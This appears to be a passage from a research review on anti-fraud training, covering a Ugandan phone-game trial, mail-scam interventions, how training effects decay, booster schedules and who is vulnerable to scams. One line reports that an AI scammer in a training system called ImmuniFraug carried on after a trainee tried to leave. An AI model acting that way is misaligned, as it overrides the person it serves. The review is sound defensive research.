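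The story teaches a single routine, "stop, check, act", which it compares to crossing the street. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that worked on the trial, explains the routine in *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*. People should first notice the risk and end the contact, then consult someone they trust, then act, for example by reporting the number. The designers based the routine on interviews with fraud victims, which revealed the scammers' familiar use of urgency and secrecy. It is close to the advice to hang up and ring back.

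The researchers randomly assigned half of the users to the game, which they could play free for three months, and half to a comparison group. According to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*, players earned 1,000 Ugandan shillings ($0.27) for finishing each of the two levels. Of the roughly 13,600 people in the game group, 10,656 started, and 93% of those finished both levels. About 73% of the game group therefore completed the game, while staff at UC San Diego Health completed 24% of their lessons.

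### Results after six to nine months

Both groups answered automated phone surveys, according to Viamo's *How gamification drives behaviour change* (Viamo is the company that delivered the game). IPA published these results:

| Share of people who | Comparison group | Game group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% | −1.4 |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% | −2.6 |
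| Shared their phone, SIM card or PIN | 19.7% | 17.6% | −2.1 |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards registered to their ID | 21.2% | 24.9% | +3.7 |
| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2% | 35.6% | +12.4 |
| Made a formal complaint of any kind | 18.7% | 24.7% | +6.0 |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% | +2.9 |

The share of people who lost money fell by a fifth, or only 1.4 percentage points. The researchers had to offer the game to about 71 people to keep one of them from losing money in those six months.

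Bird and Mazer also say that trained users were losing "20% less money", while GASA uses both that phrase and "20% less likely to lose money". The 20% matches the fall in the number of victims, since 1.4 is 20% of 7.1. The money lost would fall by the same proportion only if the frauds the game prevented were of average size, which Bird and Mazer's projections seem to assume. They estimate that offering the game to 11.4 million users would prevent 160,000 to 205,000 frauds a year and save $3.5 million to $4.5 million, or $22 per fraud, the survey average. IPA's own projection works out at $39 per fraud. If people mostly learned to avoid small frauds, the saving would be smaller than either projection.

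Most of the benefit seems to have gone to women. In the game group, 5.7% of women had lost money, the same share as in the whole group, so the share of men must also have been about 5.7%. If half of those surveyed were women, about 5.9% of untrained men had lost money, and the game made almost no difference to men.

Trained people were also 2.3 points more likely to borrow through mobile money and 5.3 points more likely to say that the service felt safer. Bird and Mazer infer that people who can tell genuine contacts from fraudulent ones use the service with more confidence. However, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, gave small business owners in Nigeria anti-fraud lessons lasting up to 25 minutes, then asked them to judge 20 messages. The lessons raised people's trust in digital finance and their confidence in their own judgement,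 but did not detectably improve their accuracy. The Ugandans' greater trust is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Their reduced losses are better evidence, and the Nigerian experiment did not measure losses.

### How far to trust the result

The survey relied on self-reports, and training can change how willing people are to admit a loss. If the game had prevented no losses but had made one victim in five too embarrassed to admit theirs, the share reporting a loss would still have fallen from 7.1% to about 5.7%. This is less likely given that trained people were much more willing to report fraud attempts, but a failed scam is easier to report than a successful one.

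Official records of complaints to Uganda's communications regulator are a useful check on the survey answers. The share of people who filed a fraud complaint with the regulator rose by 0.36 points from a base of 0.7%, or from about 7 people in 1,000 to 11. That is a rise of about half, so the 67% that Bird and Mazer give elsewhere presumably comes from a different comparison. In the survey, the share who said they had made a formal complaint rose by 6 points. Both figures could be right, because the survey question covered complaints of any kind. Some people may also have told the researchers they had done what the game taught them to do when they had not.

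Bird and Mazer's policy brief does not discuss how many people missed the final survey. If everyone answered, the confidence interval for the 1.4-point fall runs from about 0.8 to 2.0 points. If only a quarter did, it runs from about 0.2 to 2.6, which still excludes zero. Uneven dropout would weaken the result more. People who enjoyed the game may have been more willing to answer another automated call from the same service, and they may have been more careful with money to begin with.

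The researchers also tested many outcomes, and in 20 tests of a useless programme, an average of one would appear to succeed by chance. After Bird and Mazer corrected for this, the gains in knowledge, attitudes and practices all remained statistically significant, but they do not say whether the fall in losses did. Every outcome in the table moved in the direction the designers wanted, which would rarely happen by chance alone. The difference between women and men is less certain, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find one that stands out by chance.

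The projected savings also depend on people playing the game without being paid. Bird and Mazer put the cost of delivering it to all 11.4 million users at about $30,000 a year if phone companies carry the calls free, and $789,000 at commercial rates. They assume 72.7% would finish, as in the trial, where players could earn $0.54 for finishing both levels. Without the payment, fewer people might play. Paying it to everyone who finished would cost about $4.5 million, as much as the highest estimate of the savings.

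### Practice or reminders

Bird and Mazer base their conclusion that practice made the difference partly on a test of text messages. About six weeks after the main programme, everyone in the game group got seven texts that summarised the lessons and urged them to act. Some people in the untrained comparison group got two texts, which asked them to check their SIM registration and report complaints. These two texts raised their combined score for knowledge, attitudes and practices by only 0.026 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. They also filed no more complaints than untrained people who got no texts, and possibly fewer, while complaints rose among trained people.

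Bird and Mazer's explanation, that a reminder can prompt people to use a skill but can't give them one, is plausible. However, the trained group got more texts as well as the game, and no group played the game without getting texts. Half of the game group also got six extra voice messages about fraud. The 1.4 points therefore measure the combined effect of the game, payment and reminders. No group heard the same advice as a plain talk of the same length, so the trial can't show how much the choices in the game added.

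### How the game differs from an AI scam call

The game and the call that the 78-year-old woman received both use the phone and both ask the trainee to decide under pressure. They differ in most other ways:

| | Game in Uganda | Surprise call from an AI scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Recorded story | Live synthetic voice, perhaps a relative's |
| Trainee's replies | Presses a key to choose an option | Says anything, and the caller adapts |
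| Target of the scam | Two fictional characters | The trainee |
| Trainee knows it is an exercise | Yes | Not until the debrief |
| Feedback | Consequences for the characters | Debrief on the trainee's own mistakes |
| Fear | Mild, on behalf of the characters | Possibly severe |

The trial supports spoken practice that teaches people one response to many kinds of scam, and suggests that they can learn it without being deceived. Listeners made choices for Sarah and Robert, a role similar to that of the helpers in Deng and colleagues' study, who advised a possible victim instead of facing the scammer themselves.

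The trial does not show whether a conversation with an AI system would work better. A free conversation should be more realistic, because people on a real call have to think of hanging up without a keypad menu to remind them. But it might go wrong more often, as it did when the AI scammer in ImmuniFraug carried on after the trainee tried to leave. The trial also does not test scams that involve fear, a familiar voice or losses in the tens of thousands of dollars. The researchers planned to put everyone over 44 in a single age group, so the results would provide little information about people in their late seventies.

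An announced game seems to have reduced losses, so a bank that wants to justify surprise calls has to show, in a randomised comparison, that they prevent more losses than announced calls do.

### Payments to mail scammers

Researchers in the United States have measured fraud using the payments that postal inspectors intercept, rather than by asking victims. Most of these payments are meant for scammers who promise prizes or psychic predictions, and the inspectors usually return them months later with a sticker but no explanation. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) used the return addresses to find people who had recently sent money, and randomly assigned the addresses to three groups. One group got nothing more. Another got a letter from the postal inspectors telling recipients that they had paid a scammer and explaining how to recognise other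 scams. The third got the same letter with a "Be a Fraud Fighter" brochure, followed by four more mailings two weeks apart.

Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted new payments from 28.6% of the 766 addresses that got nothing, 26.2% of the 763 that got one letter and 23.5% of the 724 that got several mailings. The five-point drop with several mailings was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the smaller drop with one letter could be due to chance (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026, *Calling all fraud fighters!*).

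The campaign reduced the share of people who paid by 18%, almost the same proportion as in Uganda. But these people were four times as likely to pay a scammer as the Ugandans were to lose money, so the campaign had to reach only about 20 households to stop one from paying, compared with 71 in Uganda.

The researchers had hoped for 10,000 addresses but had fewer than 3,000. They also dropped any address from which mail bounced back, which removed 229 addresses from the group with several mailings and 186 from the group with none. This difference probably didn't create the effect. If nobody at the dropped addresses sent money, the shares for all the addresses originally assigned would be 17.8% and 23.0%, which leaves the gap unchanged. A greater limitation is that some mailings were still arriving during the four months, so part of the effect may have come from the latest reminder.

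The campaign had little effect on the people who paid most often. Among long-term victims, the share who sent exactly one payment fell from 17.7% to 11.7%, but the share who sent three or more barely changed, from 9.1% to 8.7%. In records that inspectors seized from four mail scams, 9% of victims paid more than 20 times, and they provided 62% of the money. The campaign therefore probably reduced the money sent by less than 18%.

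Nobody in this trial practised anything, which counts against the idea that only practice works. The mailings had the other advantages of coming repeatedly, from an authority, to people who had just fallen for a real scam. A bank that stops a suspicious payment has a similar opportunity to teach the customer, using the real scam instead of a simulated one.

### A warning from a bank

A single warning from a bank seems to do less. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message, mainly to clients over 40, about criminals who phone people while posing as the bank or the police. It told clients to hang up on anyone who asked for their login code, and to ring the bank. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared the bank's fraud cases in the six months before and after the message, and between clients on either side of the age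 limit. They found no significant effect, although 149 of the 247 cases were voice phishing, which the message described. The bank did not choose the recipients at random, and 247 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Trials on payment platforms can include enough users to detect such benefits. Pagel, Wei and Xie (2022), in *Survey intervention to prevent financial fraud*, registered a trial in which at least 100,000 users of the Chinese payment app Alipay would answer a survey, with half of them asked about fraud. The researchers would then count the frauds reported by users and the suspicious payments flagged by the platform. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a trial with about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform to compare written warnings, spoken warnings from an AI system, a 15-minute delay and a temporary block on payments. They planned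 to record the amount lost in each fraud, which the Ugandan survey results leave out. Neither registration lists results, and neither trial includes practice with a simulated scammer.

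## How long the protection lasts

A criminal might ring the 78-year-old woman within a week of the bank's exercise, when she will probably still remember both the fright and the advice clearly, or three years later, when she may remember only the fright. The trial of the AI scammer ROLESafe was too small to show whether its benefit lasted a month, but other researchers have followed people for between a week and a year after a lesson.

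### Three ways a lesson stops working

Decay, the loss of a training effect over time, can mean three things:

- **Forgetting:** the woman no longer knows that a demand for secrecy is a warning sign.
- **Lost vigilance:** she could still list the signs if someone asked, but a scam doesn't cross her mind when the phone rings.
- **Outdated lessons:** she remembers everything and is on her guard, but criminals have moved on to a story or a form of payment that the lesson didn't cover.

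Someone who has forgotten the signs of a scam needs the lesson again, someone who has lost vigilance may need only a prompt, and someone whose lesson is outdated needs a new one. Researchers also need different tests to detect these problems. A quiz detects only forgetting. An unannounced call that uses the scam the person practised also detects lost vigilance, and a call with an unfamiliar story can reveal an outdated lesson as well.

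Many scam victims seem to have known about the type of scam that fooled them. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims knew how the scammers operated and 67.4% said they had not considered that it might be a scam. If both figures cover the same victims, at least 38% knew the method but didn't suspect a scam. The knowledge may still have protected other people, since a survey of victims would not include them.

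Daiku and colleagues then tested whether people fail to use a warning when they are distracted. They gave some of their 162 online participants an invented warning that con artists print white letters on a black background to make readers gullible. The participants later saw a white-on-black advertisement for bottled water, which they either read carefully or viewed while doing sums. Among the careful readers, those who had seen the warning rated the advertisement as more manipulative (5.01 on a seven-point scale, against 4.20). Among those doing sums, the warning made almost no difference (4.47 against 4.35). Yet 96% of the people who had read the warning recognised it in a later memory test.

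An advertisement for water is very different from a call about a crashed car. But a caller who sobs and demands an answer takes up more attention than a few sums, and Daiku and colleagues cite research showing that acute stress makes it harder to retrieve memories. So the woman could lose much of her protection during such a call, even if she hasn't forgotten anything.

### Mock phone scams after one, two and four weeks

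The fastest decay on record comes from a very small experiment. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students phoned 48 academic staff at a Dutch university on a single Monday. The caller said the person's computer was sending spam and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

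Of the 26 untrained people, 12 (46%) obeyed the caller. Only one of the 11 who received the leaflet a week before the call obeyed (9%), but six of the 11 who received it two weeks before did (55%). The researchers concluded that such campaigns help only in the short term.

Groups of 11 are too small to support much of a conclusion. If one person in 11 obeys, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 41%, and if six do, it could be from 23% to 83%. The researchers used a test that is unreliable for such small numbers. It gave p-values of 0.031 for the one-week group against the untrained group and 0.022 for the one-week group against the two-week group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives about 0.06 for both comparisons. To reliably detect a fall from 46% to 30%, the researchers would have needed about 140 people per group.

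The groups may not have been comparable either. The researchers assigned whole departments to get the leaflet, and the staff came from only nine research groups, so a few cautious departments could have produced the result. They also counted anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet as untrained. If the leaflet went to two-thirds of the 48, as planned, about ten people who had received it ended up in the comparison group. This would make the leaflet look more effective than it was, because people who ignored it were left out of the trained group.

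Under the rule, all 11 people in the two-week group remembered the leaflet, but six of them still obeyed the caller. If the protection did fade, simple forgetting was probably not the cause. Bullée and colleagues suggest that staff may have thought the advice was for more gullible people, or that the advice may have been too abstract to come to mind during the call.

A larger experiment found that a warning's effect could last at least four weeks. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) studied 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims, according to Jensen and colleagues. Older volunteers at an AARP call centre phoned them. They warned some about the scam the researchers planned to imitate and others about a different scam, and asked a control group about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang with the mock scam, offering for $279 to help the person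 apply for a federal grant and asking them to accept a package containing information and an invoice.

Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of the experiment, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. The warning about the same scam led to more flat refusals, but it no longer worked after four weeks, as it had after two. The warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks, but it mainly moved people from accepting outright to accepting with doubts. Those people still agreed to take the package, though they would have had another chance to stop when the invoice came.

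The difference may arise because a specific warning helps only while people remember its details, whereas a warning about another scam makes them think about fraud in general. But the experiment had three groups and two delays, so each combination had only about 150 people if the groups were equal in size. That is enough to detect a fairly large effect, but not to be confident that one warning outlasts another. The experiment is therefore only a weak reason for the bank to vary the story from call to call.

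### Emails and investments after six months

The longest follow-up of a single lesson took place at a German state surveying office. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied staff who had attended a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours, part of it on phishing. At each interval the researchers asked a different group to judge 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, so that nobody improved by repeating the test. They analysed answers from 409 employees, including some who later got a reminder. For those without a reminder, the average d′, the measure of how well people tell scams from genuine messages, was as follows:

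| Time of test | People | d′ | Gain over the group tested before the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 1.02 |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 0.34 |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 0.44 |

The gain fell from 0.49 at four months to 0.34 at six, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Because the gain was statistically significant at four months but not at six, the researchers concluded that the effect had worn off and recommended a reminder every half-year. But the margin of error at six months runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no benefit and most of the original one. Combined, the groups tested at six, eight and twelve months kept about a third of the initial gain, a result at the edge of statistical significance. These results fit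 a quick loss followed by a long plateau at least as well as they fit protection that ends after six months.

The group tested before the tutorial also came from late sessions for staff who had missed the main ones, while the groups tested at four months or later came from the main sessions. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect differences between the staff in the late and main sessions.

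At six months the researchers gave four other groups a reminder, which was a text, a shorter text, a video or two interactive examples. Six months later they retested all but the shorter-text group. The people they could match to their earlier answers had an average d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0, compared with 1.55 for staff who had had no reminder. However, each group had only 12 to 17 matched people, and the gap could be due to chance. The researchers compared the reminded groups with staff tested before the tutorial, which shows that people who had both the tutorial and a reminder did better than untrained people, but not that the reminder added anything.

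The interactive examples also made people more suspicious at first. Average response bias (c) fell from 0.12 before the tutorial to −0.43 immediately after it, meaning people had become more inclined to call any email phishing. They had also become better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones.

Most of the office's employees were over 50. Reinheimer and colleagues cite memory research in which older people took longer to learn lists of words but forgot them about as quickly as younger people. If the same holds for scams, an older customer may need a longer first lesson, but not more frequent boosters.

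*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested education about investment fraud in a much larger trial. The 1,976 US adults, drawn from a nationally representative panel, watched a three-minute video, read a text with the same content or got no lesson. The lesson explained five techniques that fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns and inventing a deadline. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one. Three months later, a random half of the trained people got a second lesson in the other format. After six months, 90% of the participants took another test.

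| Average willingness to invest in frauds (1 to 10) | Straight after the first lesson | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Both, three months apart | | 5.2 |

A single lesson had a large effect on the day and no detectable effect after six months. People who had both lessons were still more wary of the frauds three months after the second, by 0.55 points after adjusting for age and other characteristics, or about a quarter of the initial effect. They were no less interested in genuine investments than untrained people, so the lessons had improved their judgement and not just made them more suspicious. About 52% of them got full marks on a quiz about spotting fraud, compared with 43% of untrained people.

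The result supports boosters, but the trial doesn't show that two lessons work better than one recent lesson. People who got a booster had their last lesson three months before the test, while the others had theirs six months before. Adding a group whose only lesson came three months before the test would have separated the effect of repetition from that of recency.

The remaining effect was also modest. Even people with both lessons were more willing to invest in the frauds (5.2) than in the genuine offers (4.6). Nearly all the benefit went to people who scored in the upper two-thirds on financial literacy or on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Among people in the lowest third on the reasoning and vocabulary tests, those who had only read the text thought their risk of losing money in a fraud was lower than untrained people thought theirs was.

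### A year of monthly tests

If the effect of one lesson fades, an organisation can continue the training. The company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries over 2024, with no more than ten to each person. Anyone who did something unsafe, such as clicking a link or entering a password, had to complete a short course before going back to work. In January, before the courses began, 8.5% of the emails led to an unsafe action, compared with an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

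The improvement lasted throughout the programme, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so easier emails may explain some of it. For example, a fake notice from the project software Jira fooled 36% of the people who got it, while a delivery notice fooled nobody.

The researchers also report that people who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. This figure seems to come from the finding that about 70% of those who failed once didn't fail again. That isn't evidence of learning, because if everyone had the same 5.1% chance of falling for each email, the average over the whole year, and learned nothing from ten tests, 78% of those who failed at least once would fail only once by chance alone.

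Newcomers provide slightly better evidence. New employees made up less than 10% of staff but about 25% of those who failed, so they failed about three times as often as their colleagues. Some of the gap may be due to their colleagues' earlier training. But newcomers also don't know what the company's real emails look like, and nobody can tell from these figures which matters more.

The researchers followed people only while the tests continued, so their study can't measure decay either. They leave open how quickly the improvement would fade if the tests stopped.

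Lessons may also become outdated. In the year's emails, urgency and authority, the signs that most courses teach, had no detectable relationship with failure, while emails that asked for help or seemed to come from inside the company fooled more people. The researchers suggest that staff had become used to the old tricks. All of these relationships were weak, but if the explanation is right, criminals could use polite requests to fool even people who remember their training perfectly.

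### What a booster has to contain

A booster is a short repeat or reminder that restores the effect of earlier training. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how quickly inoculation against misinformation fades and what a booster needs to do. The researchers tested separate groups straight after the lesson, eight or nine days later, and 29 days later. Some people got a booster on about the ninth day.

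A text that warned people about a misleading petition on climate science lost almost half its effect in eight days, falling from 0.74 standard deviations to 0.38. Over the next three weeks, the effect fell more slowly, to 0.28. People who reread the text around the eighth day showed an effect of 0.48 at the end of the month, though the difference between them and those who had read it once could be due to chance. An online game in which players spread fake news was about as effective as the text at first, but its effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days.

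The most useful experiment for designing boosters involved the 90-second video on emotional language that Wang and colleagues also tested. Here the researchers asked people to rate how manipulative posts were, and compared several kinds of booster after 29 days:

- People who saw the video once kept an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 straight after it.
- A repeat of the video left an effect of 0.25.
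- A video that reminded people of the danger, without explaining the technique again, left 0.26.
- A video that explained the technique again, without stressing the danger, left 0.44.

The last group did better than people who had no booster by about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The reminder of the danger didn't make people more motivated to resist misinformation or help them remember the lesson. In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson also resisted misinformation better. This may be partly because attentive people do well at both, but the comparison between boosters avoids this problem because the researchers assigned boosters at random.

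For a bank, this suggests that a second frightening call adds little unless the debrief explains again how the scam works. This fits inoculation researchers' advice that people need only enough threat to realise they are vulnerable. However, Maertens and colleagues tested judgements about posts, not resistance to a caller. Their participants also knew they had to judge the posts, so the experiment could detect forgetting but hardly any loss of vigilance.

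The paper is inconsistent about how long the video's effect lasts. According to its discussion section, the effect stops being significant within two weeks without a booster, but in this experiment it was still significant after 29 days.

| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Interval | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullée and colleagues | Leaflet and card holder | Obeying a fake support caller | 1 week | 9% obeyed, against 46% untrained |
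| | | | 2 weeks | None (55% obeyed) |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Warning call about the same scam | Accepting a mock scam offer | 2 weeks | Fewer people accepted outright |
| | | | 4 weeks | None detected |
| | Warning call about another scam | Accepting a mock scam offer | 4 weeks | Fewer people accepted outright |
| Reinheimer and colleagues | Tutorial | Telling phishing from genuine emails (d′) | 4 months | About half the initial gain |
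| | | | 6 to 12 months | About a third, uncertain |
| Burke and colleagues | One short lesson | Willingness to invest in frauds | 6 months | None detected |
| | Second lesson at 3 months | Willingness to invest in frauds | 3 months after the second lesson | About a quarter of the initial effect |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | Monthly tests, compulsory lessons | Unsafe actions | 12 months, tests continuing | 4.2%, down from 8.5%, no control group |
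| Maertens and colleagues | Text | Resisting a misleading petition | 29 days | 0.28 standard deviations, down from 0.74 |
| | Video | Spotting manipulative posts | 29 days | 0.23 standard deviations, down from 0.30 |
| | Video and memory booster | Spotting manipulative posts | 29 days | 0.44 standard deviations |

### How often to repeat the lesson

Because nobody knows when the real call will come, the bank should care about average protection over the whole period, not protection on the day of the exercise. Suppose, to take invented values, that a simulated scam cuts the woman's risk of losing money by 50% at first, and that this protection halves every four weeks. It is then 25% after four weeks, 12.5% after eight and about 6% after twelve. The average over T weeks is

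average cut = 0.5 × [1 − 2^(−T/4)] ÷ [(T/4) × ln 2]

Over twelve weeks this comes to about 21%. If the bank repeats the exercise every four weeks, and each repeat restores the full 50%, the average is about 36%. The same formula gives the average over a year for other schedules:

| Schedule | Exercises per year | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 6% |
| Every 26 weeks | 2 | 11% |
| Every 12 weeks | about 4 | 21% |
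| Every 4 weeks | 13 | 36% |
| Every week | 52 | 46% |

The returns diminish quickly as exercises become more frequent. Going from four exercises a year to 13 adds 15 percentage points, while going from 13 to 52 adds only 10. Few people would put up with a fake emergency every week, and they might stop answering the phone even if the exercises were much less frequent.

The bank could repeat the exercise much less often if each repetition slowed the decay. Bullée and colleagues describe how Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, found that people retain more after each repetition. Suppose that each exercise doubles the time that protection takes to halve, from four weeks to eight, then 16, then 32. If the bank repeats the exercise whenever protection has fallen to 25%, it will call in weeks 0, 4, 12 and 28, and not again until week 60. Those four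 exercises would give average protection of 36% over the 60 weeks, which would take 15 exercises if protection always halved in four weeks. Maertens and colleagues think that forgetting may slow in this way after enough boosters, but they gave people only one.

Protection may not fade as the formula predicts. In both the German results and those for the climate text, the effect fell steeply at first and then more slowly. If scam protection follows that pattern, occasional boosters would leave more of it than the table suggests. The Ugandan trial's result is also hard to reconcile with protection halving every four weeks. At that rate, protection would have had to start above 90% to average a 20% cut in victims over six months, unless the follow-up texts renewed it.

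### Renewing the skill or the expectation of a test

Monthly tests might teach people to recognise scams, or they might just keep people expecting the next test. An employee who thinks the security team is probably behind any odd email will be careful with all of them, whatever she has learned. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* can't separate these effects, since staff knew the tests were part of their training, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made them more cautious. Lain and colleagues concluded from their trial at a Swiss company that embedded training works by reminding people of the danger, so at least part of its effect in offices may come from expectation.

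The evidence that people gain skill comes mainly from studies that asked them to judge messages or offers. Burke and colleagues' second lesson improved people's knowledge and left their interest in genuine investments unchanged, which a general expectation of being tested would not explain. The memory booster worked better than the reminder of danger. But in both cases the researchers' questions prompted people to be alert, which they would have to do unprompted at home. The staff in Bullée's study had no such prompt, and those who had read the leaflet two weeks before were as likely to comply as anyone else, although the groups were too small to be conclusive.

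Expecting simulated scams from their bank can protect people for as long as the expectation lasts. If a woman who gets a scam call thinks "this might be the bank again", hangs up and rings her grandson, the criminal gets nothing, even if she was only trying to pass a test. The expectation also applies to scams the bank has never imitated, so it may be less likely to become outdated than knowledge of a particular trick.

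But it could also fail in ways that a skill would not. It depends on the programme continuing, and a customer who has heard nothing for a year will reasonably assume that the tests are over. She might also stay on the line with a real criminal because she thinks the call is a test and wants to see how it ends. None of these trials looked for that, so a bank that runs surprise calls should check for it and teach people to hang up even when they are sure the call is a test.

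A bank could test whether repeat exercises renew customers' skill at spotting scams or their expectation of being tested. It would randomly divide customers who have already done one exercise into three groups. The first would get more surprise calls, each followed by a debrief. The second would get only a monthly message saying that a test call might come, with no actual calls during the training period. The third would get nothing more. After a year, the bank would make the same unannounced call to all three groups, using a story none of them had practised, and compare their responses and their losses to real scams.

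If the message worked as well as the calls, the bank could spare its customers most of the fright. It would still have to make an occasional call to keep the message true.

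## Who is vulnerable, and whether training reaches them

However the bank schedules its calls, it assumes that the people it rings are at risk and can learn from the exercise. But people can be vulnerable in four ways: scammers may contact them more often, deceive them more easily or do them more lasting harm, and trainers may find it harder to teach them.

Few people are vulnerable in all of these ways. The Asia Business Daily's *A Society Where Voice Phishing Victims Hide* describes a Korean woman in her thirties who was about to hand over 30 million won, her wedding savings, when police came to her door. Scammers had deceived her so completely that at first she did not believe the police, but she would have had decades to earn the money back. An older woman who hangs up on nearly everyone may be much harder to fool, but she has no salary to replace her savings if a scammer does fool her.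 A man with advanced dementia may be easy to deceive and impossible to train, yet safe from phone scams because he never answers the phone.

The Korean case also shows how the advice to hang up and ring back can fail. The scammers had hijacked the woman's phone, so they answered when she rang the police. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing*, 27.5% of Korean voice phishing victims in 2021 had installed a call-interception app at the scammer's request, as had 32.3% of those aged 50 and over. Any exercise that teaches people to ring back should also teach them to use a different phone if the caller has had them install anything.

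### Age is a poor guide

American lawmakers have treated old age as the main sign of vulnerability. In *The Age of Fraud*, Toomey (2023) describes laws that punish scams against older people more harshly and let banks freeze older clients' accounts. Toomey objects that nobody had properly checked whether older people fall victim more often, and Toomey's own study suggested the opposite. In an article for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022), Toomey reports that younger adults were up to three times as likely as older ones to engage with scammers in the first year of the Covid pandemic.

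Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, reviewed the evidence on how common consumer fraud is at different ages. They found no clear sign that it is more common among older people and some evidence that it is less common, but considered the data too flawed to settle the question. The belief that older people are defrauded more often rests largely on laboratory studies of memory and trust, which Ross told Infotel (2014) never measured fraud itself. Someone with a worse memory may still avoid fraud by having more experience, buying less and taking fewer risks.

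Which age group looks vulnerable also depends on the scam. In South Korea, people in their twenties and thirties made up 52% of the victims of callers posing as officials in the first eight months of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Young Adults Caught in 'Institution Impersonation' Trap*. But people in their fifties and sixties made up 70% of the 1,423 victims of scammers posing as relatives, according to the same newspaper's *"Mom, My Screen Is Cracked"*.

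The best evidence that age does matter comes from scammers' own records. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) uses them to study 1.33 million Americans who paid mail scammers over 20 years, so it does not depend on victims reporting the fraud. Victims in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their fifties, and victims under 30 were 24% less likely. These differences are modest and apply only to people who had already paid once. Age matters more for the consequences, since older victims lose more on average and seldom go to the police, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Examining financial fraud against older adults*.

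Other traits may not help a bank identify likely victims either. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Korea Consumer Agency compared people who had and had not lost money to voice phishing, and found no significant differences in gender, schooling, financial circumstances or anti-fraud education. The newspaper does not give the sample size, and a small sample could miss real differences. People may also seek out anti-fraud education because they have been scammed, which would hide any benefit of that education.

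### A fake agency calls 644 people

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* gives a closer look, because the 644 people its researchers contacted already belonged to a long-running study of ageing with yearly cognitive tests. The subjects were nearly 86 years old on average, and 82 of them had dementia. The researchers worked at Rush University in Chicago and at the investor education foundation of FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms.

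The invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" sent everyone two letters, emailed the 223 people with an address on file, and tried to phone everyone twice. A live caller said there was suspicious activity on the person's file and asked them to confirm their details. The 441 people who did not engage neither answered the phone nor called the agency, and many may simply have been out. The first round of calls reached 125 people and the second reached another 61, so a criminal who kept calling would have reached more.

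The 16.4% who engaged without scepticism are a share of everyone the researchers tried to contact. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 106 (52%) showed no scepticism. The agent did not use the pressure that real scammers use, so the researchers expect a criminal would have done better.

People with dementia were easier to deceive but harder to reach:

| | People | Never spoke to the agent | Spoke, but were sceptical | Spoke without scepticism |
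|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 82 | 63 (77%) | 4 (5%) | 15 (18%) |
| Without dementia | 562 | 378 (67%) | 93 (17%) | 91 (16%) |

People with and without dementia fell for the call at almost the same rate. But of those who spoke to the agent, 15 of the 19 with dementia (79%) showed no scepticism, compared with 91 of the 184 without it (49%). Nineteen is a small sample, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

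The table also shows that a failed test reveals little about someone's health. WLRN (2024), a public broadcaster, mentions research suggesting that being easy to exploit may be an early sign of cognitive disease. But in the Rush experiment, 14% of those who fell for the call had dementia, compared with 13% of everyone contacted. A bank should not conclude from one failed exercise that a customer is in cognitive decline.

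Knowledge of scams made more difference. On a scale from 1 (most aware) to 7 (least aware), people who engaged without scepticism averaged 2.55, compared with 2.25 for the sceptics and 2.17 for those who never spoke to the agent. The gap of 0.38 between the highest and lowest averages is about half a standard deviation. The people who engaged without scepticism were still the least aware after the researchers excluded those with dementia. The sceptics did best on financial literacy, but that advantage was no longer statistically significant without the people with dementia.

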